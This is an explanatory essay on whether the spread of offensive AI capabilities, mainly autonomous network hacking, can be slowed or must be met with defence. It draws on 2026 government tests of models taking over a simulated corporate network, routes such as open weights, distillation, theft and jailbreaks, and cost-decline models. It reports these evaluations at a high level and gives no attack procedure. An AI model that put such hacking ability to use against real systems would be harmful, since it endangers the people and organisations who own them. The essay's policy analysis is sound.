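# Can the spread of offensive AI capabilities be slowed, or must it be met with defence?

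## What it means for an offensive AI capability to spread

An offensive AI capability is something an AI system can do that materially helps a person carry out an attack, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or guiding work on a biological weapon. A few well-funded companies usually build the first systems with such a capability. Other people get the same capability later, sometimes within months, and researchers call this diffusion, or spread. Governments, AI companies and security researchers disagree about whether anyone can stop or slow it, and about how much effort should go into defence instead.

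A case from 2026 shows how such a capability can spread. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic, the American company that made it, had let only selected organisations use it. Three months later Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports one complete takeover in ten attempts. Moonshot then published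 the model for others to run on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, behind Mythos Preview at step 22 and, by July, the best American models at 28.5. The network was also an easy target. Nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the testers had built a path through it and given the model its first foothold. The capability that spread was therefore the ability to take over a small, weakly defended network some of the time. That capability has since improved. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, on three new networks with stronger security, Moonshot's next model, downloadable since November, matched a restricted Anthropic model from June.

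Hacking skill of this kind is dual-use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the term for AI's capacity to serve both civilian and military ends, and it also fits any technology that can protect as well as harm. In software the two uses overlap almost completely, because attackers and defenders both start by searching for flaws. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it has since been fixed. A criminal with the same model could have kept the flaw secret and exploited it.

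Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numerical values that effectively make up the model, and whoever holds the weights controls it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the benefits to users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks, and rely on a tool that no provider can change or retire. But the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. Users can also undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, often with little effort.

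### Routes of spread

Most people use an AI capability through a developer's service, so the developer decides who has access, and a government can put pressure on the developer. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, as Martin reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). A company notice linked from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the order as suspending all access to Mythos 5 and to another model, Fable 5. On either account, access to the service could be cut off. This control is incomplete, however. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that users can "jailbreak" a model, talking it past its safeguards, without needing its weights. Users also keep any exploits they have already written when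 their accounts are closed.

A developer can decide not to publish a model's weights, or a government with authority over the developer can forbid publication, but only before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's skill at writing working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. AISI's December result concerns the same model, which refused none of the hacking tasks, so the reduction left much of its hacking ability in place.

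A capability can also spread when a second developer trains its own model to the same level. This requires no permission from the first developer and involves no transfer that could later be reversed. By 2024, Bernardi and colleagues note, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more compute than GPT-3, the OpenAI model that had been remarkable in 2020. Such developers are limited mostly by compute. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains that regulators find compute convenient to control because big data centres are expensive and hard to hide, and very few firms make the chips. Governments that control chip exports can therefore obstruct a developer who needs an enormous cluster. They have far less control over someone training a small model, spreading the work across scattered machines, or improving a model that is already public, and Kembery expects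 all of these to matter more.

A developer can reach the same end faster through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's owner can try to spot and block customers who are collecting answers for this purpose, but cannot take back answers already collected. It is uncertain how well distillation transfers hacking skill. On a test of 41 recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the best models did so on 20 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain this gap.

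Offensive capabilities can also spread when someone steals a model's weights. Only the developer's own security can prevent this, and it has to hold against insiders as well as outside hackers. Weights can leak without a break-in too. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request in 2023, and a week later the weights were on the open internet. Such a leak is as irreversible as publication, and so is a theft if the thief passes the weights on. If an intelligence service steals a model and keeps it secret, the theft poses less risk from terrorists than a public leak does, but possibly more from the intelligence service itself.

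Of these routes, only access through a service can be reversed. Controls on the others have to work before the weights, outputs or know-how get out.

### Halting, delaying, or choosing who goes first

In arguments about "nonproliferation", the policy of keeping a capability from those who do not yet have it, some people want to halt the spread permanently and others want only to delay it. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to halt it permanently, at least where terrorists are concerned. But when she presses other advocates, she finds that many of them want something milder, such as delaying open releases of new capabilities by a year or two so that defenders can prepare, and she does not object to that.

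A developer can also accept that a capability will spread and try to control who gets it first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it gave to a group of large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It announced no plan for general release and warned in the same announcement that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". By October it had turned the arrangement into three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

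Any attempt to keep autonomous network attacks out of public hands failed when Kimi K3's weights went online. Defenders still got a head start of more than three months, and if that was the aim, its success depends on how they used the time. Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws when it announced the programme, but it was still withholding the details of many because no fix existed yet.

It also matters which actors a policy is meant to keep from getting the capability. Rival states have money, engineers and spies, and can train models of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect to deny them much, and propose to restrain them with the threat of sabotage against any project that aims at dominance. They reserve nonproliferation for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Terrorists are few and mostly lack expertise, but even one successful attack may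 be too many, so a policy aimed at them has to block almost all access. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear what such a group could do with step-by-step help from an AI system.

Criminals fall between the two. There are many of them, they want money, and they only need a model good enough to attack badly defended victims. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime already costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, so a policy that only reduced the number of attacks would still be worth having. The categories also overlap, since North Korea is a state that has stolen billions through hacking. An open-weight release reaches all of these actors on the same day, whichever of them a government was worried about.

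### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Much of the disagreement comes down to Toner's distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is defined by the frontier, the most capable set of AI systems at a given date, whatever those systems can do. For example, a government might want to limit how many countries can build them. A fixed-capability target is defined by one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice break into the power grid, and it stays the same as the technology improves.

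Building the best model gets more expensive every year, but reaching any particular level of ability gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. Toner writes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She asks the reader to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and eventually watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

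A measure that works for one purpose can therefore be useless for another. Export controls on chips may well limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of processors that a frontier model requires, but they will not stop someone from running eight of them at home. Bernardi and colleagues make the same point in terms of relative and absolute capability, and add that rules tied to an absolute level would eventually have to cover small firms and perhaps private citizens. In July 2026, American developers were well ahead of Kimi K3, so a policy of preserving their lead was succeeding, but a policy of keeping the ability to complete "The Last Ones" from the public would have failed.

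Toner mentions a counterargument in a footnote: if defenders always have better models than attackers, the frontier may be what counts after all, since a stronger model can find and close the holes that a weaker one would use. She grants that this can work to some extent in some cases. It works worst where repairs are slow, because finding a hole does little good until someone can fix it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the software running power and water systems may go unpatched for years or even decades, because operators cannot interrupt the service or because the firm that wrote it no longer exists.

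### Having a model and using it

Having an offensive capability also doesn't guarantee being able to use it. The standard account of this difference is Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which comes from the study of armies. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that a state or armed group can adopt a new way of fighting only if it has the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change its recruitment, training and operations to suit. On this theory, rich states gain from innovations that are expensive but require little organisational change. Large, successful organisations tend to struggle when an innovation forces them to remake themselves, which lets smaller, nimbler ones get ahead.

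Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, as Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), but it was devoted to the battleship and used carriers mainly to launch spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies, which were less committed to battleships, saw that a carrier could be a floating airfield. The Soviet Union spent decades trying to learn carrier warfare and failed. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required little reorganisation, while suicide bombing was cheap but required difficult organisational change. Horowitz uses this to explain why al-Qaeda adopted suicide bombing while the older and more established Provisional IRA and Basque group ETA did not, according to Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.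 Horowitz measures a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, but scholars writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum on international security, object that size would be a better measure.

In 2018 Horowitz expected compute to be the main financial barrier to military AI. He also gave reasons why the barrier might not last. A trained algorithm is software that needs far less computing power to run than to create, and commercial demand tends to spread a technology around the world faster than military demand does. He was writing about narrow systems, each built for one task. A model that carries out a network attack by itself also lowers the organisational barrier, since it does work that used to require a skilled team. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too big for a home computer, but its size is a small obstacle to anyone who can rent servers. Martin reports that each successful attack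 by Kimi K3's successor cost about $42 in AISI's tests.

Some of the organisational barrier remains. AISI's testers gave the models initial access to the network, and no defender was trying to remove them. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 showed relevant skills and made meaningful progress on a harder set of problems, but produced no verified solution. A criminal gang would also have to choose its victims, break in, stay hidden and make money from the intrusion. On Horowitz's theory, a small gang may well learn all this sooner than a large military bureaucracy.

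### Control first, defence first

Hendrycks and colleagues prioritise control because they think attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure, so wide access would help attackers more than everyone else. They propose tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models and building in safeguards against misuse. Toner argues that defence should be the priority. Any fixed level of ability becomes cheap to reach, she argues, so trying to deny access permanently would grow steadily more intrusive and still fail. She thinks governments would do better to use the time before freely available models catch up with restricted ones to strengthen hospitals, utilities and software.

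The positions are closer than their labels suggest. Toner supports limited delay, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree that technology which favours the defender should spread widely. Bernardi and colleagues take a position between them, supporting both restrictions on what developers release and preparation for the harm those restrictions don't prevent. The remaining dispute is over how much time controls can give defenders, and whether defenders can move fast enough to use it.

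## The argument that the spread cannot be stopped

Some writers think that controls cannot give defenders any useful time. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece against pausing AI development or negotiating an AI version of the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, says it is "too late to deter developers from building hacking weapons". As evidence, it cites Chinese hackers who have already used an open-weight hacking system against Taiwanese government websites. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future*, which argues against relying on chip controls, says AI looks "less like uranium and more like malware". Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, "Knowledge, once spread, cannot be uninvented."

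None of them sets out the whole argument. Assembled from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Some actor will always have the motive and the means to build a given capability, or to release a model that has it.
2. One irreversible release is enough to put the capability within everyone's reach.
3. Falling costs keep adding to the number of actors who can build it.
4. Controls cannot tell dangerous work from ordinary work, so they cannot stop one without stopping the other.

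Therefore every capability that anyone reaches will become widespread.

5. A control that cannot last is worth little.

Therefore effort should go to defence.

People who accept much of this still disagree about what to do. The International Center for Law & Economics wants companies to harden and monitor the AI systems they deploy. Amir thinks a pause in AI development is politically impossible, but he calls the determinism "partial" and wants rules for the most dangerous uses, starting with a requirement that humans authorise lethal force. Kembery expects controls on computing power to weaken and proposes controls on access to models and on the security of research ideas.

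### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Calling the spread of a capability inevitable can mean that it will happen eventually, that it will happen on roughly the present schedule, or that it will happen whatever anyone chooses. Death is inevitable in the first sense, but medical care can delay it. Much of the argument's force comes from readers taking evidence that a capability will spread eventually as evidence that nobody can affect when it spreads.

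The best-known statement about the long run is the "Technological Completion Conjecture" in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009). The conjecture is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease. Bostrom argues that neglecting a line of research only postpones its results, because either people find another route to the same capability or general progress makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He adds that the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too hard to develop even with unlimited time, or if people could develop the necessary technology but never do.

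The conjecture gives no dates. It concerns only whether a capability is obtained, so a single laboratory that kept its model locked away would satisfy it. Bostrom notes that people may never use a capability they obtain, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws in force at the time. Someone can therefore believe the conjecture and consistently support delay.

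There is some reason to expect AI breakthroughs to come at a roughly fixed time, set by the price of computing. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, says in *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, a set of interview excerpts, that researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computing was cheap enough for the ideas to matter. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, so a late discovery was as unlikely as an early one. But this argument applies only to discovery, because a company that already has a model decides when to publish the weights.

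The claim that a capability will spread whatever anyone chooses is much stronger, because it would have to hold even if every government with authority over a capable developer forbade publication. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives reasons to doubt that history supports it. States and companies have abandoned or delayed many technologies that people at the time thought inevitable, from weather weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. These cases are easy to overlook because nobody sees a weapon that was never built, and historians tend to assume it would not have worked. Restraint has been more likely where development was long and produced nothing profitable along the way, where one institution owned the project, or where the public disliked it, but Maas finds these conditions weak or missing in AI.

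### Competition and technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes societies more than they shape it. Dafoe told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that between the 1960s and the 1980s, writers such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul described technology almost as an independent force. Later historians and sociologists, the "social constructivists", replied that anyone who looks closely finds only people making decisions, often without knowing where they would lead. Nothing guaranteed, for example, that the bicycle would end up looking as it does. Dafoe thinks their methods suited individual inventions but could not explain long, regular trends, such as the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

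Dafoe's own explanation for the spread of technology is competition. To critics of determinism, who often say that technology merely opens a door, he answers that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must eventually copy it or lose resources to the adopter. The technology then spreads even if most of the groups would have preferred a world without it.

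The introduction to *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* gives the example of Japan, whose rulers had deliberately limited technology for centuries. In 1853 an American commodore, Matthew Perry, arrived with steam-powered warships and forced the country to open to trade. Within 15 years a new government was racing to catch up. The case supports Dafoe's argument, but it also shows how long restraint can last when the pressure is low. Verfassungsblog lists a Japanese ban on firearms that lasted 250 years. The pressure also varies over time. *Technological Change and the International System* uses more than 90,000 observations to study twenty major technologies since 1820, and finds that adoption sped up and slowed down in waves that differences between countries and between technologies do not explain.

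Competition is a good explanation for why states and companies build offensive AI, but a weaker one for why companies publish it. A state gains an advantage if it can break into its rivals' networks, and a company wins customers with a better coding model, which will usually also be better at hacking. But publishing a model also gives it to competitors. Kembery wrote in 2024 that publishing the details and weights of a very expensive model would be "financial suicide" for a leading company. Companies behind the leaders have less to lose and may gain users, which could be why Moonshot published Kimi K3. There is therefore good reason to think that somebody will build a given capability, but whether anybody publishes it soon afterwards depends on the business plans of a few companies, which can change.

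### Does the belief help to make itself true?

Some critics argue that calling AI's advance inevitable helps bring it about. Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024), in *AI as “Unstoppable” and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, note that both supporters and critics of AI describe its advance as unstoppable. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that this "veneer of inevitability" gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The blogger jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, goes further and argues that people call something inevitable in order to make it happen.

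The belief that the spread is inevitable can help bring it about, but only under some conditions. Suppose two companies would each prefer to keep a dangerous model private as long as the other does the same. If each expects the other to publish, both will publish, because holding back would lose them customers without preventing the spread. If each expects the other to hold back, both will hold back, so either expectation proves correct. But if each company would publish even if it were sure that its rival would not, their beliefs about inevitability make no difference, and only a change in incentives would stop them.

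Many people in AI say they are in the first position. The introduction to the Dafoe excerpts describes companies, countries and researchers who worry about AI but push ahead because they think less careful actors would get there at about the same time anyway. People have an obvious interest in describing themselves this way, but if they mean it, a credible promise of restraint from the others would change what they do. Such a promise is hard to make credible. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. Amir thinks that trust is what is missing and that more hopeful language won't create it.

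Dafoe takes the objection seriously but warns against giving people who want to shape history "a naive model of what's possible". He sensibly advises them to work elsewhere if competition will cancel out their efforts in one place, but he does not advise them to give up. He himself works on controls at a company that keeps the weights of its most capable models private.

### How long until somebody releases it?

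A simple calculation helps to test the premise that some actor will always release. Suppose that *n* actors have a model with a certain capability and that each has a chance *p* of releasing it in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back for the year is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The average wait for the first release, in years, is 1 divided by that chance. The values of *n* and *p* below are invented to show how the two interact.

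| Actors | Yearly chance for each | Chance of a release within a year | Chance of no release for two years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 35% | 2.4 years |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 60% | 4.4 years |
| 50 | 10% | 99.5% | under 0.01% | 1.0 years |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 0.6% | 1.1 years |

In all four rows a release is certain in the long run, so the argument is right on that point, but the delay varies a great deal. With five actors, a policy that halves each one's chance of releasing adds two years to the average wait, and makes two years without a release more likely than not. Many of the advocates Toner questioned were asking for about two years. With fifty actors, the same policy adds about a month.

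Falling costs therefore make a release much more likely, because they increase *n*. If five actors could release the capability in the first year, ten in the second and twenty in the third, each with a 10% chance of doing so per year, the probability of a release within three years would be 97%. It would be 79% if the number stayed at five.

Even in the long run, release is certain only if *p* does not keep shrinking. If five actors each had a 10% chance of releasing the capability in the first year, and that chance halved every year, there would be a 36% chance that none of them ever released it. Halving is an optimistic assumption for any fixed level of ability, since publishing an old capability usually becomes less controversial with time.

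The calculation also treats the actors as independent, and they aren't. Few companies publish weights close to the frontier, and their governments can influence all of them at once. Suppose five companies answer to one government, which is equally likely to ban publication or allow it. Under a ban none of them publishes, and otherwise each has a 20% chance of publishing every year. Each company's overall chance of publishing in the first year is still 10%, and the chance that at least one does is 34%, not far below the 41% for independent companies. But if the government sticks to its policy, the chance that any of them ever publishes is only 50%, because it depends on one political decision rather than on a separate chance for each company every year.

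No single government can influence every likely publisher. When the US government cut off access to Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026, the company pointed out, according to Amir, that other companies' systems already had the flaw that had prompted the order. The US government can act quickly against an American company, but not against Moonshot, which is in Beijing. The US and Chinese governments would have to act together to influence every likely publisher at once, which raises the problem of trust again.

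The actors can also depend on one another in ways that make control harder. If one of the five independent companies in the first row of the table promises never to publish, the yearly chance of a release falls from 41% to 34%, provided the others don't react. But the other four might see an opening in the market, and if the chance for each rose from 10% to just over 12%, the overall chance would be back to 41%. Dafoe has this sort of counterpressure in mind when he warns that a system can counteract people's efforts. Even if every company obeyed a ban, the risk of theft and leaks would remain.

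The premise that one release is enough holds up well for model weights. But a release makes only that model's abilities available, and the developer's next model stays private until somebody releases it too. Each new capability spreads on its own timeline, so losing control of one does not make it pointless to control the next.

### Falling costs and ordinary-looking work

The premise about falling costs is largely true. Most of the people who become able to build a hacking model will not want to publish one, but if 500 independent actors each have a 1% chance of doing so within a year, the chance of at least one release is more than 99%. However, the premise leaves out the period before costs have fallen, when very few actors have the capability and the top half of the table applies. Controls can achieve the most in that period, and the argument gives no reason to think it is too short to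 use.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, discussed the premise about ordinary-looking work in a 2000 essay for Wired on genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale). He argued that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to check whether people have given up a technology. Nuclear technology was comparatively easy to check, because its civilian and military uses were reasonably separate and instruments could detect tests and radioactivity. The newer technologies had no such division, and private companies everywhere were developing them for profit.

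AI fits Joy's description of the hard cases. Amir observes that an inspector can examine a cascade of centrifuges or a reactor but cannot inspect a model in the same way. Training that improves a model's programming will usually improve its hacking as well, so an inspector could not rule out a gain in offensive capability even if the developer answered honestly about the purpose of a training run.

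But a government could control publication without identifying anyone's purpose, by making it depend on how a finished model performs in tests like AISI's. Publishing weights is a public act, so it is much easier to notice than a secret laboratory. Such rules would keep a useful model from hospitals and universities as well as from criminals, and they would not affect a developer who trains a model in secret and keeps it. Dual use therefore means that controls block legitimate uses and leave gaps, which is a good reason to use them sparingly, but it does not make them impossible. Joy took a similar view of verification in his own fields, calling it difficult but not unsolvable. He expected it to require inspections on an unprecedented scale and a real loss of privacy.

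The four premises together make it likely that most offensive capabilities will eventually become widespread. They don't show that this will happen on the present schedule or regardless of what anyone chooses. While the number of capable actors is small, the timing depends heavily on what a few companies and governments decide.

### From "it will spread" to "defend instead"

The premise that a temporary control is worth little is a judgement about value, and it does not follow from the earlier premises, which are only predictions about what will happen. A fire door that holds for half an hour is well worth installing if everyone can leave the building in ten minutes, but nearly worthless if they are locked in. Similarly, the value of a temporary control on AI depends on what defenders can do before it fails. Someone who thinks defenders will waste that time, or that the control does more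 harm than the attacks it postpones, has a reason to reject it, but its eventual failure is not in itself a reason.

People who argue that the spread cannot be stopped sometimes rely on controls themselves. The Washington Free Beacon piece objects that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the nonproliferation treaty, which began with five recognised nuclear states. It then credits American power with doing far more than treaties to prevent the spread, because most American allies stopped short of building a bomb when they trusted the United States to defend them. If that is right, the treaty was weak but another policy worked. The International Center for Law & Economics objects to treating chip controls as a "master key", but someone could agree and still want some controls.

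The final step, that controls will fail and so money should go to defence, also assumes that defence works. Joy denied this in Wired, where he rejected the idea of building a shield against each dangerous technology. He cited as a precedent the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions of the plan, thought that local defences might let through only a few per cent of missiles, at vast expense, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy any dangerous self-copying ones. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a system from attacking the living world it was supposed to protect. He concluded that nobody could build adequate shields in time,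 and that the side effects of developing them would be at least as dangerous as the original threat.

Joy therefore called for "relinquishment", limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He relied on the same facts that now support the case for defence. Ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining and anyone can copy them, and "Once they are out, they are out." On this reasoning, the easier a capability is to copy, the stronger the case for never building it. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. As he told it, the United States recognised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so it was safer not to create them.

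Joy's proposal has serious weaknesses. It requires agreement among competitors and intrusive inspection, and the premises about motive and dual use are reasons to doubt that he could have got either. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Relinquishment also comes too late for any capability already in public hands, as some hacking skills now are. Joy also misjudged the timing. He thought the breakthrough needed for machines that assemble products molecule by molecule was quite likely within 20 years, but 26 years later nobody has built such a machine.

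Joy's doubts about shields were also about particular technologies, especially self-copying ones that might spread faster than anyone could respond. Software is easier to defend in one respect, because a defender who finds a flaw can often remove it, which defeats every attack that relied on it. Defenders cannot make a similar repair against a biological attack. The case for putting defence first may therefore be sound for some offensive capabilities but not others, even if all are equally certain to spread. Where defence cannot work, the certainty of spread is a reason to stop anyone from building the capability in the first place, as Joy wanted.

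## Why a given capability becomes cheaper to reproduce

How quickly a capability spreads to new actors depends on how fast the cost of reproducing it falls. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from such figures and builds a simple model of how capabilities spread even if nobody publishes, leaks or steals anything.

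In the model, a developer spends *i* dollars on training. Chips turn the money into computing operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ gives the number of operations the money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance those operations produce. Performance is directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts the next word. A capability, such as exploiting a software flaw, appears once performance passes a certain level. Better chips improve *f*ₕ over time, and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ.

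Suppose these improvements together multiply what a training dollar buys by *r* each year. A level of performance that costs *i* dollars today will then cost *i*/*r*^*t* dollars after *t* years. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because it lets more people reach the same level. By then, a budget of *i* dollars will also buy as much as *i* × *r*^*t* dollars buys today, which they call the performance effect.

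Leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread because they benefit from the performance effect too. Suppose a large company can spend $100 million on training, a smaller firm $10 million and a research group $1 million, and *r* is 3. If the company can only just reach some capability today, the firm will reach it in 2.1 years and the group in 4.2. But by the time the firm does, the company's $100 million will do what $1 billion would do now, and the company may well have found a second, more dangerous capability. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time before many others can reproduce a capability the "critical period".

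The leader's advantage shrinks where there is little left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves them and everyone else catches up. Some dangerous capabilities may never need a big budget. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

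### How long a higher price delays someone

As an illustration, suppose again that the cost of a given level falls threefold a year. A capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four. Now suppose that a control makes compute *c* times dearer for an outsider. The outsider has to wait until progress has cut the cost by the same factor, so

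delay = ln *c* / ln *r*

If compute becomes ten times more expensive, the delay is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years, whether the capability first cost $1 million or $1 billion. A hundredfold increase would be far harder to enforce and would only double the delay, to 4.2 years. The formula applies only to people who cannot raise more money, so a government willing to pay the higher price is not delayed.

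A control that shuts outsiders out of better chips, instead of raising the price once, causes a delay that keeps growing for as long as the control holds. If the threefold yearly improvement consists of a twofold gain from algorithms and a 1.5-fold gain from chips, outsiders stuck with old chips keep only the twofold gain, and a hundredfold fall in cost takes them 6.6 years instead of 4.2. By contrast, rules that apply only to training runs above a certain size become less effective as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that such rules would probably become unworkable if the improvement continued.

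### How fast the cost is falling

The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). This contribution from chips is fairly well known, but the contribution from software, meaning better algorithms and training data, is much less certain.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 tests. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability increases with extra compute when the training method stays the same, and attributes the rest of the improvement to software. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year, but estimates from the three families ranged from almost no fall to fiftyfold. A few months later, Anson Ho, the lead author, reviewed the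 evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold, and he warned that this guess could easily change.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. It measures how fast the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of ability falls. This is close to what matters for the spread of a capability, but the estimate depends on very few models. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models alone implies an improvement of more than 200 million times in a year.

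The table multiplies each software estimate by 1.5 for cheaper chips.

| Software estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost | $100 million level after two years | Delay if compute is ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 3-fold | $11 million | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 9-fold | $1.2 million | 1 year |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 15-fold | $440,000 | 10 months |
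| MIRI | 60-fold | 90-fold | $12,000 | 6 months |

The threefold rate in the illustration is therefore at the slow end. On Ho's best guess, the same control would delay reproduction by ten months instead of 2.1 years.

### Savings that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests that assumption. It looks for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and other researchers (2024) estimated for language-model algorithms between 2012 and 2023.

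The researchers first changed a small language model one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together, including the change of basic design, made the model 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

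They then trained models of different sizes in two designs: the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer had a larger advantage at larger scales, needing about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, far less than the largest models used, gave an advantage of about 350 times. A second change, a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, also helped mainly in large runs. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct. In very small training runs, algorithms may have improved only twentyfold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement the researchers attribute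 to chips.

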